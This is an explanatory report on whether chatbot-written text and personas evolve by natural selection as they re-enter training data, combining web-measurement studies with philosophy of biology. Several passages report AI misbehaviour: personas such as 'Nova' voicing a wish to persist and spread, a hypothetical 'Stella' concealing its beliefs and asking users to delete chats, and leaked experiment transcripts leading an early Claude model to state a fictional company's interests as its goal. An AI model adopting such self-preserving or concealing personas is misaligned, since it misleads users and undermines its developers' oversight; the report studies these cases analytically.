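# Whether model-generated text evolves by natural selection

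## What is being asked, and how does a model's text reach later models?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to write from large amounts of existing text, and earlier language models wrote a growing share of it. People publish what a chatbot wrote, or a company stores it. Some of that text then helps train the next model, which writes more text, in a cycle this report calls the text loop. In biology, a population evolves by natural selection when its members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer descendants because of those traits. Some writers on AI think that the text in the loop evolves in this way. Others suspect that "evolves" is only a figure of speech here.

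Chatbots use the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" more often than people do. Someone asks a chatbot for a product description, gets one that contains the construction, and puts it on a website. A developer's software copies the page, the page goes into the training material for a new model, and that model becomes slightly more likely to use the construction. The construction has had something like offspring. If people also shared pages with the construction more than pages without it, more of those pages would end up in training material. The construction would then be spreading because of its own characteristics, which is what natural selection means when the claim is literal.

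In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted wording typical of chatbots on English-language web pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The "not just X" construction rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026. Use of a list of words common in chatbot text, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from about 12 to 26. These counts show that such wording passes from models to the web, but not that later models learn it there, because it would become more common whenever chatbots wrote more of the web. Both figures were a little lower in early 2026 than in late 2025, while AI's share of the web kept rising, so newer models may use this wording less than earlier ones did.

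### How a model learns

A language model takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

Most of the learning happens in pretraining, when the model predicts each next token in a training corpus, the body of text from which it learns. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Each page influences the weights, mixed with the influence of everything else in the corpus, but the model mostly does not store the pages themselves. When it later generates text, it uses the weights and not the pages.

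A freshly pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers improve it by fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. These later stages are together called post-training. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, the pretrained model can already play an "Assistant" character, among many others from its training text, and post-training makes it more likely to play knowledgeable and helpful versions of that Assistant. A recognisable character like this is called a persona, and much of the argument about selection concerns personas rather than phrases.

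### The public route

A model's text can reach a later model through the open web. Someone posts the text, and a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page. Developers remove duplicates and pages they judge poor or unsuitable from the crawled pages, and pretrain a new model on the rest. People then post what the new model writes.

Many developers get their web pages from Common Crawl, a foundation that has published regular scans of the web since 2008. Its recent scans average about 2.7 billion page captures each. Some developers also crawl the web themselves. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists both Common Crawl and pages that the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot, collected between March 2024 and July 2026, by which time models had written a sizeable part of the web.

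In one documented case, model-generated text accidentally entered a later model's training data and affected what that model wrote. Researchers had run experiments that placed a model in a fictional situation where a chicken-farming company called Jones Foods was involved in its training, and they put the transcripts online. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card (a document on a model's testing and safety) for Claude Opus 4 that about 150,000 of these transcripts got into that model's pretraining data, without the opening instructions that set up the fiction. An early version of Opus 4 then sometimes wrote as though the fiction were true, mostly when a prompt used the experiment's unusual scratchpad format or raised animal welfare. When greeted with "How are you?" in that format, it listed prioritizing Jones Foods' interests as one of its goals, then replied politely that it was doing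 well.

Text about a model can be published on a website and reappear recognisably in a later model's writing. This is useful evidence of some kind of inheritance but poor evidence of selection, because the transcripts entered the training data as a block and nobody had passed them on for being catchy. Anthropic attributes the effect to the size of the dataset and to a distinctive format close to one used later in training, advantages that an ordinary blog post lacks.

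### The internal route

Developers can train a model on model-written text that no one has posted online. They call this text synthetic data and now make it in bulk. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually open account of the practice. DatologyAI, which prepared the corpus for Arcee's Trinity models, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code. To produce about 6.5 trillion of those, it selected good pages from web crawls and had models rewrite them, for instance as questions and answers, in a more instructional tone, or with the information packed more tightly. About a trillion more were synthetic text in languages other than English, and about 800 billion were code. Trinity Large, the biggest of the models, was trained on 17 trillion tokens, including text that was not synthetic.

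When a model rewrites a page, the facts come from the original author and the wording comes largely from the model. If what spreads is a manner of writing, the internal route can carry it in huge volume while the subject matter still comes mostly from humans.

A company can train on text from models that belong to others. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean developer SKT built a corpus of roughly 8.2 trillion tokens that combined newer web crawls with synthetic data from open models and from SKT's own. Anthropic used some synthetic data from models it has never released. Its summary for Claude Opus 5 also covers chats and coding sessions from users who allow their use, and data from employees' work with internal models. Chat logs include the model's replies, so stored conversations are another way for model text to reach later models without being published.

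The same model can be trained on text from both routes. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists public internet data and synthetic data from other models as parts of a single training mix, and says that it removed duplicates and sorted the material with classifiers. How much control such filtering gives developers over what gets copied is a large, separate question.

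### How much of the web models now write

The amount of model text on the public route depends on which pages are counted. Bestvater and colleagues drew about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl scans made between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran them through Open Pangram, a program that detects statistical patterns typical of AI writing. In the July 2026 scan, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. But most of the web is old, and among pages published since ChatGPT came out, the share was over a third.

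Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl scans and corrected more thoroughly for detector errors. They estimated the detectors' false-positive rate from pages written before 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a language model, and the false-negative rate from texts of known origin. After correction, about 24% of all pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and by 8.1 a year after that.

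For English-only pages, the corrected figure is 32.8%, about three times what Bestvater and colleagues found across the same archive with one of the same detectors. Both teams count AI editing as well as AI writing. But Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for the detectors' errors, adding an estimate of the pages the detectors missed. It is unclear whether this explains the threefold gap, which is a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrow interval around either number.

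Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a third count, which covers only new articles. The firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl with publication dates up to March 2026. Mainly AI-generated pieces made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and have stayed at around half since early 2025. The AI-generated share of all pages can still rise while the share of new articles holds steady, because new pages keep adding to the old ones. A steady share of new articles fits less well with a rise that is speeding up, and the extra growth may come from shop pages, business sites and other pages that are not articles.

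None of these figures is the share of AI text in a training corpus. Visokay and colleagues found AI text in 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, such as those of dog-walkers and roofing contractors, against 11.6% on the most-linked sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. A developer who prefers well-linked or institutional sources will therefore take in much less of it than one who keeps everything. Even so, they expect earlier models to increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones. Earlier models could have this influence even if no phrase or persona spread more than another because of its traits.

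### The case for selection, and the suspicion against it

Raymond Douglas made an early argument that selection acts on the loop, using personas as the case. One model can produce a great many characters. A user can ask for Barack Obama and get a passable Obama, but more often the character depends on indirect cues such as the tone of the conversation and the user's apparent beliefs, and on which characters the corpus made easy to produce. Some characters leave more text behind than others, because users post the striking conversations and other people write about them. The transcripts and the commentary both go into later corpora, and they also teach users what to expect, and so what to look for. Characters that people discuss therefore get a larger place in the next model than characters that nobody mentions.

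Douglas illustrates this with two characters. Chatbots have tended to call themselves "Nova" when telling users that they want to go on existing and want word of them to spread. "Stella" is an imaginary character that also believes it is conscious, but denies it to the user and asks the user to delete the conversation. Even if models produced the two equally often, only Nova would end up in a corpus.

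The reasoning holds up and requires no intention from anyone, but no measurement backs it. Douglas also points out that people have found Sydney, the notorious persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in Meta's Llama models. A much-discussed character can evidently spread to another company's model. Showing selection would take more evidence, because Sydney may have spread less because of its own qualities than because Microsoft put it in front of a very large public.

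In a later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas shifted the claim from personas to the pattern of information behind them. That pattern can live in models and in people, as a virus lives in cells, and the persona is only a symptom of it. Douglas calls the comparison with parasites an analogy and lists places where it may fail. For example, these patterns can recombine far more freely than a parasite's genes, and people control the training process. The essay also makes falsifiable predictions, which most discussions of ideas as viruses have not done.

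*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyzes the loop mathematically, using very simple text generators that learn from a shared public record and add their own text to it. The paper separates two forces that act on the record. Drift removes rare wordings when, by chance, nobody samples them. Selection determines what enters the record through publication, ranking and checking. Selection in this sense includes an editor's deliberate choices as well as a crowd's attention, so one can accept all of Riis's theorems and still doubt Douglas's argument.

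The bluntest doubt comes from a commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, who argued that AI personas do not evolve by natural selection at all. The commenter reasoned that an algorithm sets the weights to improve predictions or raise scores, that copying weights between machines introduces no errors for selection to work on, and that nothing in the process resembles a genome passed from parent to child with small changes. In this view, anyone who wants to predict the next persona should study the goals of the people who run the company. Another commenter replied that "Darwin still applies", because popular models bring in money and their makers then reuse similar data and methods. A further reply placed the process between blind evolution and planning, like much of human culture. For example, people kept the ways of preparing food that worked, even though they didn't know why.

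The objection that copying is error-free holds for weights, but what might evolve in the text loop is phrases, habits and personas, and those do change as they pass from model to page to model. The lack of a genome is a more serious problem. If too little passes from a text to its supposed descendants, they are descendants only in a figurative sense.

If selection is only a metaphor, an unwanted habit traces back to the people who publish, rank and filter text, and the remedy is for them to choose differently. If selection is literal, text could become good at spreading without any person or model intending it. Douglas infers that developers who screened out every persona with manipulative aims would still leave the sincere, likeable ones that happen to get people posting, and that examining those personas' intentions would not reveal the problem.

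## What does evolution by natural selection require?

The usual definitions of natural selection don't mention genomes. Darwin didn't know about genes, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who wrote perhaps the most cited short definition, left open how offspring come to resemble their parents. So the lack of anything like a genome in the text loop, which was one objection to selection among personas, doesn't rule it out. Whether text qualifies depends on exactly what the definition requires, and that has turned out to be harder to state than it looks.

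### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin published a first version of the requirements in 1970. The members of a population must differ in their bodies or behavior, the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness must be heritable, meaning that parents who contribute a lot to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same. Much of this discussion draws on *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), in which the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith examines Lewontin's version closely.

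That last requirement is too strong. Suppose that tall people have more children than short people in one generation, that height runs in families, and that in the next generation height doesn't affect how many children people have. The population has become taller through selection because the children inherited height, even though they inherited no reproductive advantage.

Lewontin's later version, from a 1985 book, asks only for heritable traits. Godfrey-Smith quotes it in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*. In paraphrase, it has these conditions:

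- Variation: members of a species differ in their traits.
- Heredity: the differences are partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Differences in fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either at once or some generations later.

Variation is the easiest requirement to meet. Selection needs differences to act on, and web pages obviously differ. The differences don't have to arise at random. Selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, though Godfrey-Smith adds that selection may then explain less of the result. This matters for text because people who prompt chatbots and edit the replies are not producing random mutations.

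Heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than strangers do. A child much shorter than its tall parents still counts as evidence of heredity if its height is closer to theirs than a stranger's would be. Lewontin doesn't say what has to transmit the resemblance. The biologist John Endler, whose version Godfrey-Smith also discusses, adds that the resemblance must be at least partly independent of a shared environment. Otherwise, two plants in the same poor soil would seem to show heredity just because both were stunted.

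In Lewontin's wording, fitness is a count of offspring. Many biologists and philosophers prefer to define it as a tendency to have a certain number. For example, an organism with an equal chance of having no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, whichever happens. The textbook chapter treats the second definition as optional, since biologists agree on the underlying facts whichever definition they use.

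Counting offspring alone includes cases that nobody wants to call selection. Organisms with some trait may have more offspring by luck, which is one form of drift, or because the trait occurs alongside another that causes the increase. For example, if a site is popular for its recipes and its owner is fond of the word "tapestry", then "tapestry" will spread without having helped. Godfrey-Smith excluded such cases in 2007 by requiring a cause. In that formulation, evolution by natural selection is change due to variation that offspring inherit and that causes different rates of reproduction. A phrase therefore has to be part of the reason for the copies, not just correlated with their number.

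None of these definitions separates natural from artificial selection. Godfrey-Smith regards that distinction as unimportant within biology, and points out that preference and choice play a key role in many cases of "natural" selection, whether or not humans are involved. A peahen choosing a mate and a farmer choosing a bull both make some traits more common. So these definitions don't rule out selection in the text loop just because people do much of the choosing.

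### Why the conditions don't guarantee change

Lewontin wrote in 1985 that the conditions are "necessary as well as sufficient", so that any trait satisfying them may be expected to evolve. Godfrey-Smith uses small invented populations to show that this is false.

In one of them, six organisms reproduce without sex. Three are short (height 1), and each has one offspring of height 1. Two are tall (height 2), and each has one offspring of height 2. The sixth is also tall and has seven offspring, four of height 2 and three of height 1. Height varies, tall parents average three offspring while short parents average one, and tall parents have taller offspring on average. Every condition holds, but the average height is 1.5 among both the parents and their twelve offspring.

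The problem is that the parent with by far the most offspring passes on its height poorly. A measure of heredity that weights all six parents equally misses this, because it gives each of the two tall parents that pass on their height well as much weight as the prolific one. Text could easily have the same problem. The posts people copy most may also be the ones they most like to paraphrase, in which case the wording of those posts would have high fitness but poor heredity.

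In another example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, rich people have more children and wealth runs in families, but children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. The two effects can cancel exactly, leaving average wealth unchanged. In a third example, two kinds of cell both divide in two, but one takes a day and the other takes two days. Counting offspring per cell shows no difference in fitness, yet the faster kind takes over the population. By the same logic, a habit of style that gets back into training data within months has an advantage over one that takes years, even if both pass on the same number of copies per cycle.

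Godfrey-Smith doesn't conclude that the conditions are useless. The problem is expecting one short statement both to cover every real case of natural selection and to predict when change will follow. A definition broad enough to cover every case can't guarantee change, because a guarantee requires assumptions such as generations that don't overlap and inheritance that isn't biased in one direction. In the case of text, this means that a phrase can fail to spread even though selection favors it, or spread for reasons unrelated to selection, such as models starting to produce it from scratch. Separating the effects of selection from these other effects takes some arithmetic.

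### The Price equation

George Price published the standard tool for this in 1970. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) introduces it with apples. A shop has three, with quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a shopper buys the best one. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket. If the shopper had handled every apple before choosing, and the bruising had lowered each score by 0.05, the average in the basket would be 0.85. The total change of 0.35 would then consist of 0.40 from selection and −0.05 from bruising.

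The equation makes the same split for any population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, z̄ is the average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of descendants it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. (Godfrey-Smith's versions have no division by w̄, because they define fitness relative to the average from the start.)

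Cov(w,z)/w̄ is the selection term. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with high values of the trait leave more descendants than average, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when there is neither pattern.

The transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄, covers everything else. For each parent, Δz is the average trait value of its descendants minus its own value. E averages over all the parents, and w gives more weight to those with more descendants. If every descendant were an exact copy of its parent, the transmission term would be zero.

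The trait can be something a text either has or lacks, such as a phrase. Texts with the phrase get z = 1 and texts without it get z = 0, so z̄ is the fraction of texts that carry the phrase. Suppose four texts out of ten carry it. Carriers leave 1.5 descendants each on average, and the other texts leave 1 each. Of the carriers' descendants, 60% keep the phrase, and 5% of the other texts' descendants gain it.

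| | Texts | Descendants per text | All descendants | Descendants with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Without it | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10 | 1.2 | 12 | 3.9 |

The phrase was in 40% of the texts and is now in 3.9/12, or 32.5%. (The fractions of a text are averages.)

The selection term is the covariance of w and z divided by the average fitness. The average of w × z across the texts is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60, and the product of the two averages is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the covariance is 0.12. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.2 gives 0.10. With perfect copying, the frequency would have risen from 0.40 to 0.50.

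For the transmission term, a text with the phrase has a value of 1 and its descendants average 0.6, so Δz is −0.4. For a text without the phrase, Δz is +0.05. The weighted average is 0.4 × 1.5 × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 1 × 0.05 = −0.21, and dividing by 1.2 gives −0.175. Selection adds 0.10 and faulty copying removes 0.175, so the frequency falls by 0.075 to 0.325. Someone who looked only at the totals would see the phrase declining and might well conclude that selection was working against it.

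Selection still slowed the phrase's decline. If carriers had no advantage and left 1 descendant each, the phrase's frequency would have dropped further, to 27%. If the same rates held every generation in a large population, the phrase would settle at 20% of texts, compared with about 11% without the advantage. For it to hold steady at 40%, the carriers' descendants would have to keep it 75% of the time.

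The same arithmetic applies to the six organisms. The selection term is +0.25 because tall parents have more offspring. The transmission term is −0.25, entirely because of the prolific tall parent's three short offspring, so the two terms cancel.

Philosophers disagree about how to divide up the change. Samir Okasha prefers a version that compares a parent's fitness with its offspring's trait rather than with the parent's own. In the ten-text example, this version attributes only 0.055 to selection and puts the loss from copying at 0.13, though the total is the same. Godfrey-Smith replies in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that neither version is correct, because part of the change (−0.045 in this example) depends on fitness and inheritance together, and each version has to count it under either selection or copying. There may therefore be no single true figure for how much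 selection contributed, even when everyone agrees that it made the phrase more common.

A more serious limitation is that the equation holds for any population, including the apples, which don't reproduce. A positive selection term shows that texts with the phrase left more descendants, but it takes other evidence to tell whether the cause was the phrase, the recipes or luck.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

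Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, treats the question as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no one. It defines a Darwinian population as a collection of particular things that "has the capacity to undergo evolution by natural selection" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book). *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection* (Bourrat 2019) describes a minimal Darwinian population as one with variation, differences in reproductive output, and inheritance, which need not be perfect. Such a population meets Lewontin's conditions and possibly no others.

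Paradigm cases are populations that can also evolve complicated and useful new structures, as animals evolved eyes. Marginal cases only roughly satisfy even the minimal conditions. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book with his replies, gives examples of minimal and marginal cases. The cells of a worker ant are a clear but minimal case. They vary, they divide, daughter cells resemble their parents, and some mutations affect how fast a cell divides, but they can never evolve much. A human tribe that grows without founding daughter tribes is a marginal case, because growth takes the place of reproduction.

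What moves a population toward the paradigm end? Godfrey-Smith proposes five dimensions and says that the list is incomplete.

Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, improvements disappear faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

Abundance of variation is how much difference there is for selection to act on. Single letters of DNA, which the biologist David Queller suggested treating as members of Darwinian populations, are an extreme case. Godfrey-Smith replies that such a population has only four possible kinds of member, so once all four exist, selection can make one kind more common, but nothing new can appear. The same is true of a phrase that a text either has or lacks. A study that counts such phrases could find selection changing their frequency but not building anything, because that requires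 traits that can change step by step.

Competition is the extent to which one member's reproduction reduces that of others. Members of a population can differ in fitness without competing, if the success of some doesn't reduce the reproduction of the rest. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the populations in which paradigm natural selection can happen, though not the only important one. A fixed-size training corpus would create such competition, since each page added takes the place of another, but a corpus that grew to include everything would create much less.

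A fitness landscape is smooth when a small change in a trait causes only a small change in fitness, which lets a population improve by small steps. In a rugged landscape, a small change may greatly reduce fitness, and the population gets stuck with its current form. The landscape for jokes is probably rugged, since one wrong word can ruin a joke. A general tendency toward a warm tone, by contrast, can increase or decrease gradually.

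The last dimension is how far success depends on intrinsic character, meaning the properties a thing has regardless of what else exists and where. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives limb length as an example of an intrinsic property and being struck by lightning as an example of an extrinsic one. When differences in reproduction come mostly from extrinsic properties, the process looks more like drift than selection. A text's wording is intrinsic, while the website it appears on is extrinsic, as was the advantage Sydney had from being shown to Bing's users.

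Bourrat points out a gap in the intrinsic character test. Two animals are equally prone to a disease, but only one happens to catch it. That animal burns fat to fight the illness and has fewer offspring as a result. How much fat an animal carries is an intrinsic property, so Godfrey-Smith's criterion would count this as selection, though any biologist would call it bad luck. To fix this, Bourrat also asks whether the property would have been different under different circumstances. This matters for text, which picks up many of its features from accidents in its past, such as who happened to edit it.

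O'Connor has a different worry, which is that an animal may inherit some traits more faithfully than others, so it isn't obvious how to measure the fidelity of a whole population. Godfrey-Smith accepts this and falls back on rough scores, perhaps only "high" and "low", calling the scheme a heuristic device. O'Connor isn't fully satisfied, because two populations could get the same average score and evolve quite differently. For example, one might have a moderately smooth fitness landscape throughout, and the other a landscape that is half flat and half jagged. A rough score wouldn't help, because neither population is clearly the "high" one.

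I think this objection is right for text, and the practical answer is to score traits separately. A persona, a stock phrase and a factual claim may be copied with very different fidelity in the same corpus, and an average over all three wouldn't describe any of them.

### Are replicators necessary?

Many people know natural selection through Richard Dawkins, who argued that it needs replicators. He presented genes as the main example in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and later defined a replicator as anything that is copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists the basic properties of replicators in his account as longevity (in the form of copies), fecundity and copying fidelity. Dawkins described organisms as "vehicles" that genes build and ride in. He proposed that culture has replicators too and called them memes.

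The philosopher David Hull refined the scheme in 1980 by distinguishing replicators from interactors. A replicator is an entity that passes on its structure largely intact. An interactor is an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment, in a way that makes some replicators more successful than others. When moths evolve darker wings in sooty places, the genes are replicators and the moths are interactors. Hull and Dawkins disagreed about some cases, such as organisms that reproduce without sex. Hull thought such an organism could be a replicator, while Dawkins thought only its genome could, because changes to the organism's body don't pass to its offspring.

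Godfrey-Smith (2000) argues in *The Replicator in Retrospect* that selection doesn't need replicators. Selection requires heredity, and heredity requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than randomly chosen pairs. With sexual reproduction, a child may differ a great deal from either parent and still meet that standard. Copying is by far the most important way to produce this resemblance on Earth, but any other mechanism that produces it would also work.

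In a numerical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, selection has an effect without high-fidelity copying. One organism has size 0.75 and leaves three offspring, with sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. Another has size 1 and leaves four, with sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. Most of the offspring differ in size from their parent, and the larger parent's offspring are only slightly larger on average (0.90 against 0.85). The average size still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. If both parents had left the same number of offspring, with each set's average unchanged, the overall average would have stayed at 0.875, so the small increase is due to selection.

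Godfrey-Smith keeps the concept of a replicator but defines it more carefully. One thing is a replicate of another if the two are similar in relevant respects and the earlier one helped cause the later one in a way that explains the similarity. A photocopy qualifies, even though the original page does not copy itself. A bird's song probably qualifies too. A young bird hears an adult sing and later sings a similar song. In between, the song exists only as a structure in the young bird's brain that is nothing like sound. A phrase that passes from a page into a model's weights and then into its output would be copied in a similarly indirect way.

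When too many other causes contribute to the similarity, though, no single thing is the replicator. Godfrey-Smith thinks this happens constantly in human culture. Genuine cultural replicators might be rare, or limited to theoretically unimportant cases involving photocopiers.

Bourrat defends part of the older view, arguing that natural selection acting alone requires perfect inheritance, because imperfect copying introduces changes that selection didn't cause. Biologists call those changes mutation. In the ten-text example, Bourrat's "pure" selection would take the phrase from 40% to 50%, and the faulty copying is a separate process. I don't think this conflicts with Godfrey-Smith on anything that matters for text, since both accept that a population with imperfect copying can change partly because of selection.

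Whether copying is perfect also depends on the level of description. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that two things may be copies of each other under a coarse description but not under a finer one. For example, a paraphrase may copy an argument very well even though it copies the sentence poorly. Without a principled way to choose the level, the person describing a paragraph partly decides whether it has "replicated".

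Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who defended memes, reviewed Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book in 2011. He admired it and thought that placing populations on a set of dimensions might be its most valuable contribution. But he used the same method to dispute the book's view of replicators. He argued that if being a Darwinian population is a matter of degree, being a replicator can be too, and cases of selection without clear replicators are just marginal cases in which "replicatorhood is close to zero". Dennett also suspected that Godfrey-Smith's imagined populations only seem to lack replicators because nobody has described how their inheritance works. He challenged Godfrey-Smith to describe a mechanism, even an imaginary one, by which tall parents reliably have tall children without a hidden replicator.

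The point about degrees is fair, but it makes the claim that selection needs replicators much weaker. If something can count as a replicator with almost no fidelity, that claim is hardly different from saying that selection needs heredity, which nobody in this debate denied.

Dennett's other complaint bears more directly on text. Dennett thinks that what passes from parent to offspring is information, and offers a thought experiment. A couple have their genomes sequenced. A computer combines the two sequences at random, as sex would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. No physical part of either genome reaches the child, yet Dennett says the child is plainly the couple's offspring. Godfrey-Smith agrees, and only denies that this makes reproduction in general a matter of transmitting information. For Godfrey-Smith, structure in the parent must lead, however indirectly,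 to similar structure in the offspring. So neither would refuse to call one text the offspring of another merely because a computer was involved in producing it. For the same reason, text's reliance on outside machinery to reproduce is no obstacle. Godfrey-Smith counts HIV as a paradigm case, and it relies on outside machinery too.

The psychologist Liane Gabora takes a stricter view in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution* (2011). Gabora argues that natural selection applies only where organisms inherit a protected set of instructions and don't pass on what they acquire during their lives. For example, a rat that loses its tail doesn't have tailless young. But people who hear an idea rework it before passing it on, and the next person gets the reworked version. Gabora concludes that natural selection is the wrong framework for culture, with or without replicators.

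Lewontin's conditions contain no such rule about acquired changes, so this is a proposal for a narrower definition. Gabora's factual argument for it is that acquired changes can accumulate so fast that they swamp the effect of selection. This can happen, and the transmission term in the Price equation would then be much larger than the selection term. But whether it is larger for a given kind of text has to be measured, and the answer could differ between a stock phrase and a philosophical argument.

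A population can therefore contain replicators without being Darwinian, or be Darwinian without containing replicators. An office memo that people photocopy for years is a replicator, since even its smudges get copied, but there is no selection among the copies if nobody ever prefers one version to another. A model's stylistic habit might reach later models too loosely to be called copying. It could still evolve by selection if models that learned from text with the habit showed it more than other models did, and if the habit helped the text get into training data. Showing that a model can reproduce a passage word for word would establish that the passage is a replicator, but not that it got into the corpus because of anything in its wording.

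## What in model-generated text could reproduce?

In the example with ten texts, each text had a known number of descendants. Nobody has such numbers for real text, because counting descendants requires first deciding what counts as one individual and which later individuals descended from it. Until then, neither fitness nor the selection term in the Price equation has a definite value.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, describes reproduction as one or more parents making a new individual of broadly the same kind. His test for a unit of selection amounts to Lewontin's conditions and is the same for genes, organisms, artifacts and ideas, though he admits that for some of these it is hard to work out what reproduction would involve. His 2009 book sets a practical minimum of knowing "who came from who" and roughly where one individual ends and another begins. A candidate must therefore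 be countable and have identifiable parents, and its descendants must be able to reproduce too.

### Reproducing with borrowed machinery

Godfrey-Smith sorts reproducers into three kinds. Simple reproducers, such as cells, need food and other outside conditions but contain the machinery to reproduce. Collective reproducers, such as animals, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers rely entirely on machinery outside themselves. A virus, for example, enters a cell and causes it to copy the virus's genetic material and make protein coats for new virus particles. These are idealized types, and many real cases fall between them. The essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* counts genes and viruses as clear scaffolded cases and memes as a less clear one.

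It can be hard to tell reproduction from growth in collectives. A grove of quaking aspen may look like hundreds of trees but share one root system, so a new trunk could be an offspring or just more of the same plant. Godfrey-Smith judges such cases by three measures, each a matter of degree. A bottleneck is a narrow stage in the life cycle, often a single cell, from which everything regrows, so one small mutation there can affect the whole body. A germ line is a set of parts that specialize in reproduction, such as the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Integration is how far the parts work together and divide labor. Humans score high on all three. An oak has much less of a germ line, and an aspen sprouting from its roots also lacks the one-celled bottleneck. Godfrey-Smith says these measures don't seem to help with simple or scaffolded reproducers, so the lack of a germ line doesn't count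 against treating a phrase as one.

Text could only be a scaffolded reproducer, because the machinery that brings a web page's wording back in a chatbot's reply, chiefly training and sampling, is all outside the page. The closest biological comparison is a retrovirus such as HIV, whose genetic material is RNA. The infected cell copies the viral sequence into its own DNA, later transcribes it back into RNA, and builds new virus particles. Text also passes through a very different form, the model's weights, before it comes back as text.

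An important difference from a retrovirus is that a web page usually has no separate place in the model's weights, because training mixes its influence with that of every other page. A retrovirus has its own stretch of the cell's DNA, from which the cell can copy the whole sequence.

The philosopher James Griesemer, quoted in Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is a piece of an organism that can grow into a new one, like a seed. Offspring must therefore be made partly of matter from their parents and must develop the ability to reproduce. *Reproduction in Complex Life Cycles* (2022) likewise treats biological reproduction as a material process. A chatbot's reply contains no physical piece of a web page, so text doesn't reproduce by Griesemer's definition.

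Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses would fail the same test. The infected cell makes both the RNA and the protein of each new particle, so the parent contributes no matter except by accident. Yet retroviruses reliably pass on small variations and are among the clearest cases of evolution. He calls this formal reproduction because the parent determines the offspring's form but supplies none of its material. The form can also come from one parent and the material from another. When Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome in 2010, Godfrey-Smith wrote in an email that it had one formal parent and one material parent. The email appears in the exchange with Dennett and colleagues.

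This reply succeeds, because Lewontin's conditions include no requirement about matter. But formal reproduction also has unclear cases. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold. The "offspring" protein already existed, and only its shape came from the "parent", so Godfrey-Smith considers prions a very dubious case of reproduction. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot to polish a draft, the model's habits reshape an existing text. Counts of AI text on the web include many such pages.

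### The candidates

| Candidate | Can people count it? | Can they identify its parents? | Can its descendants have descendants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Yes | Yes, if a model rewrote a known page; otherwise rarely | Rarely |
| Phrase | Yes, by searching | Only as a large group of earlier uses | Yes |
| Habit of style | Only as a rate | Only as a large group of texts | Yes |
| Persona | Roughly | Sometimes, if it is distinctive | Probably |
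| Idea | Only with a rule for what counts as the same idea | Rarely | Yes, often without a model |
| Model | Yes | Usually, at least for its developers | Yes |

Documents are the easiest to count. Some, such as the rewritten web pages in Trinity's corpus, have an obvious parent. But those pages then went into pretraining with everything else, and nobody could trace a later page to any one of them. The lineage ends after one step unless someone rewrites the rewritten page.

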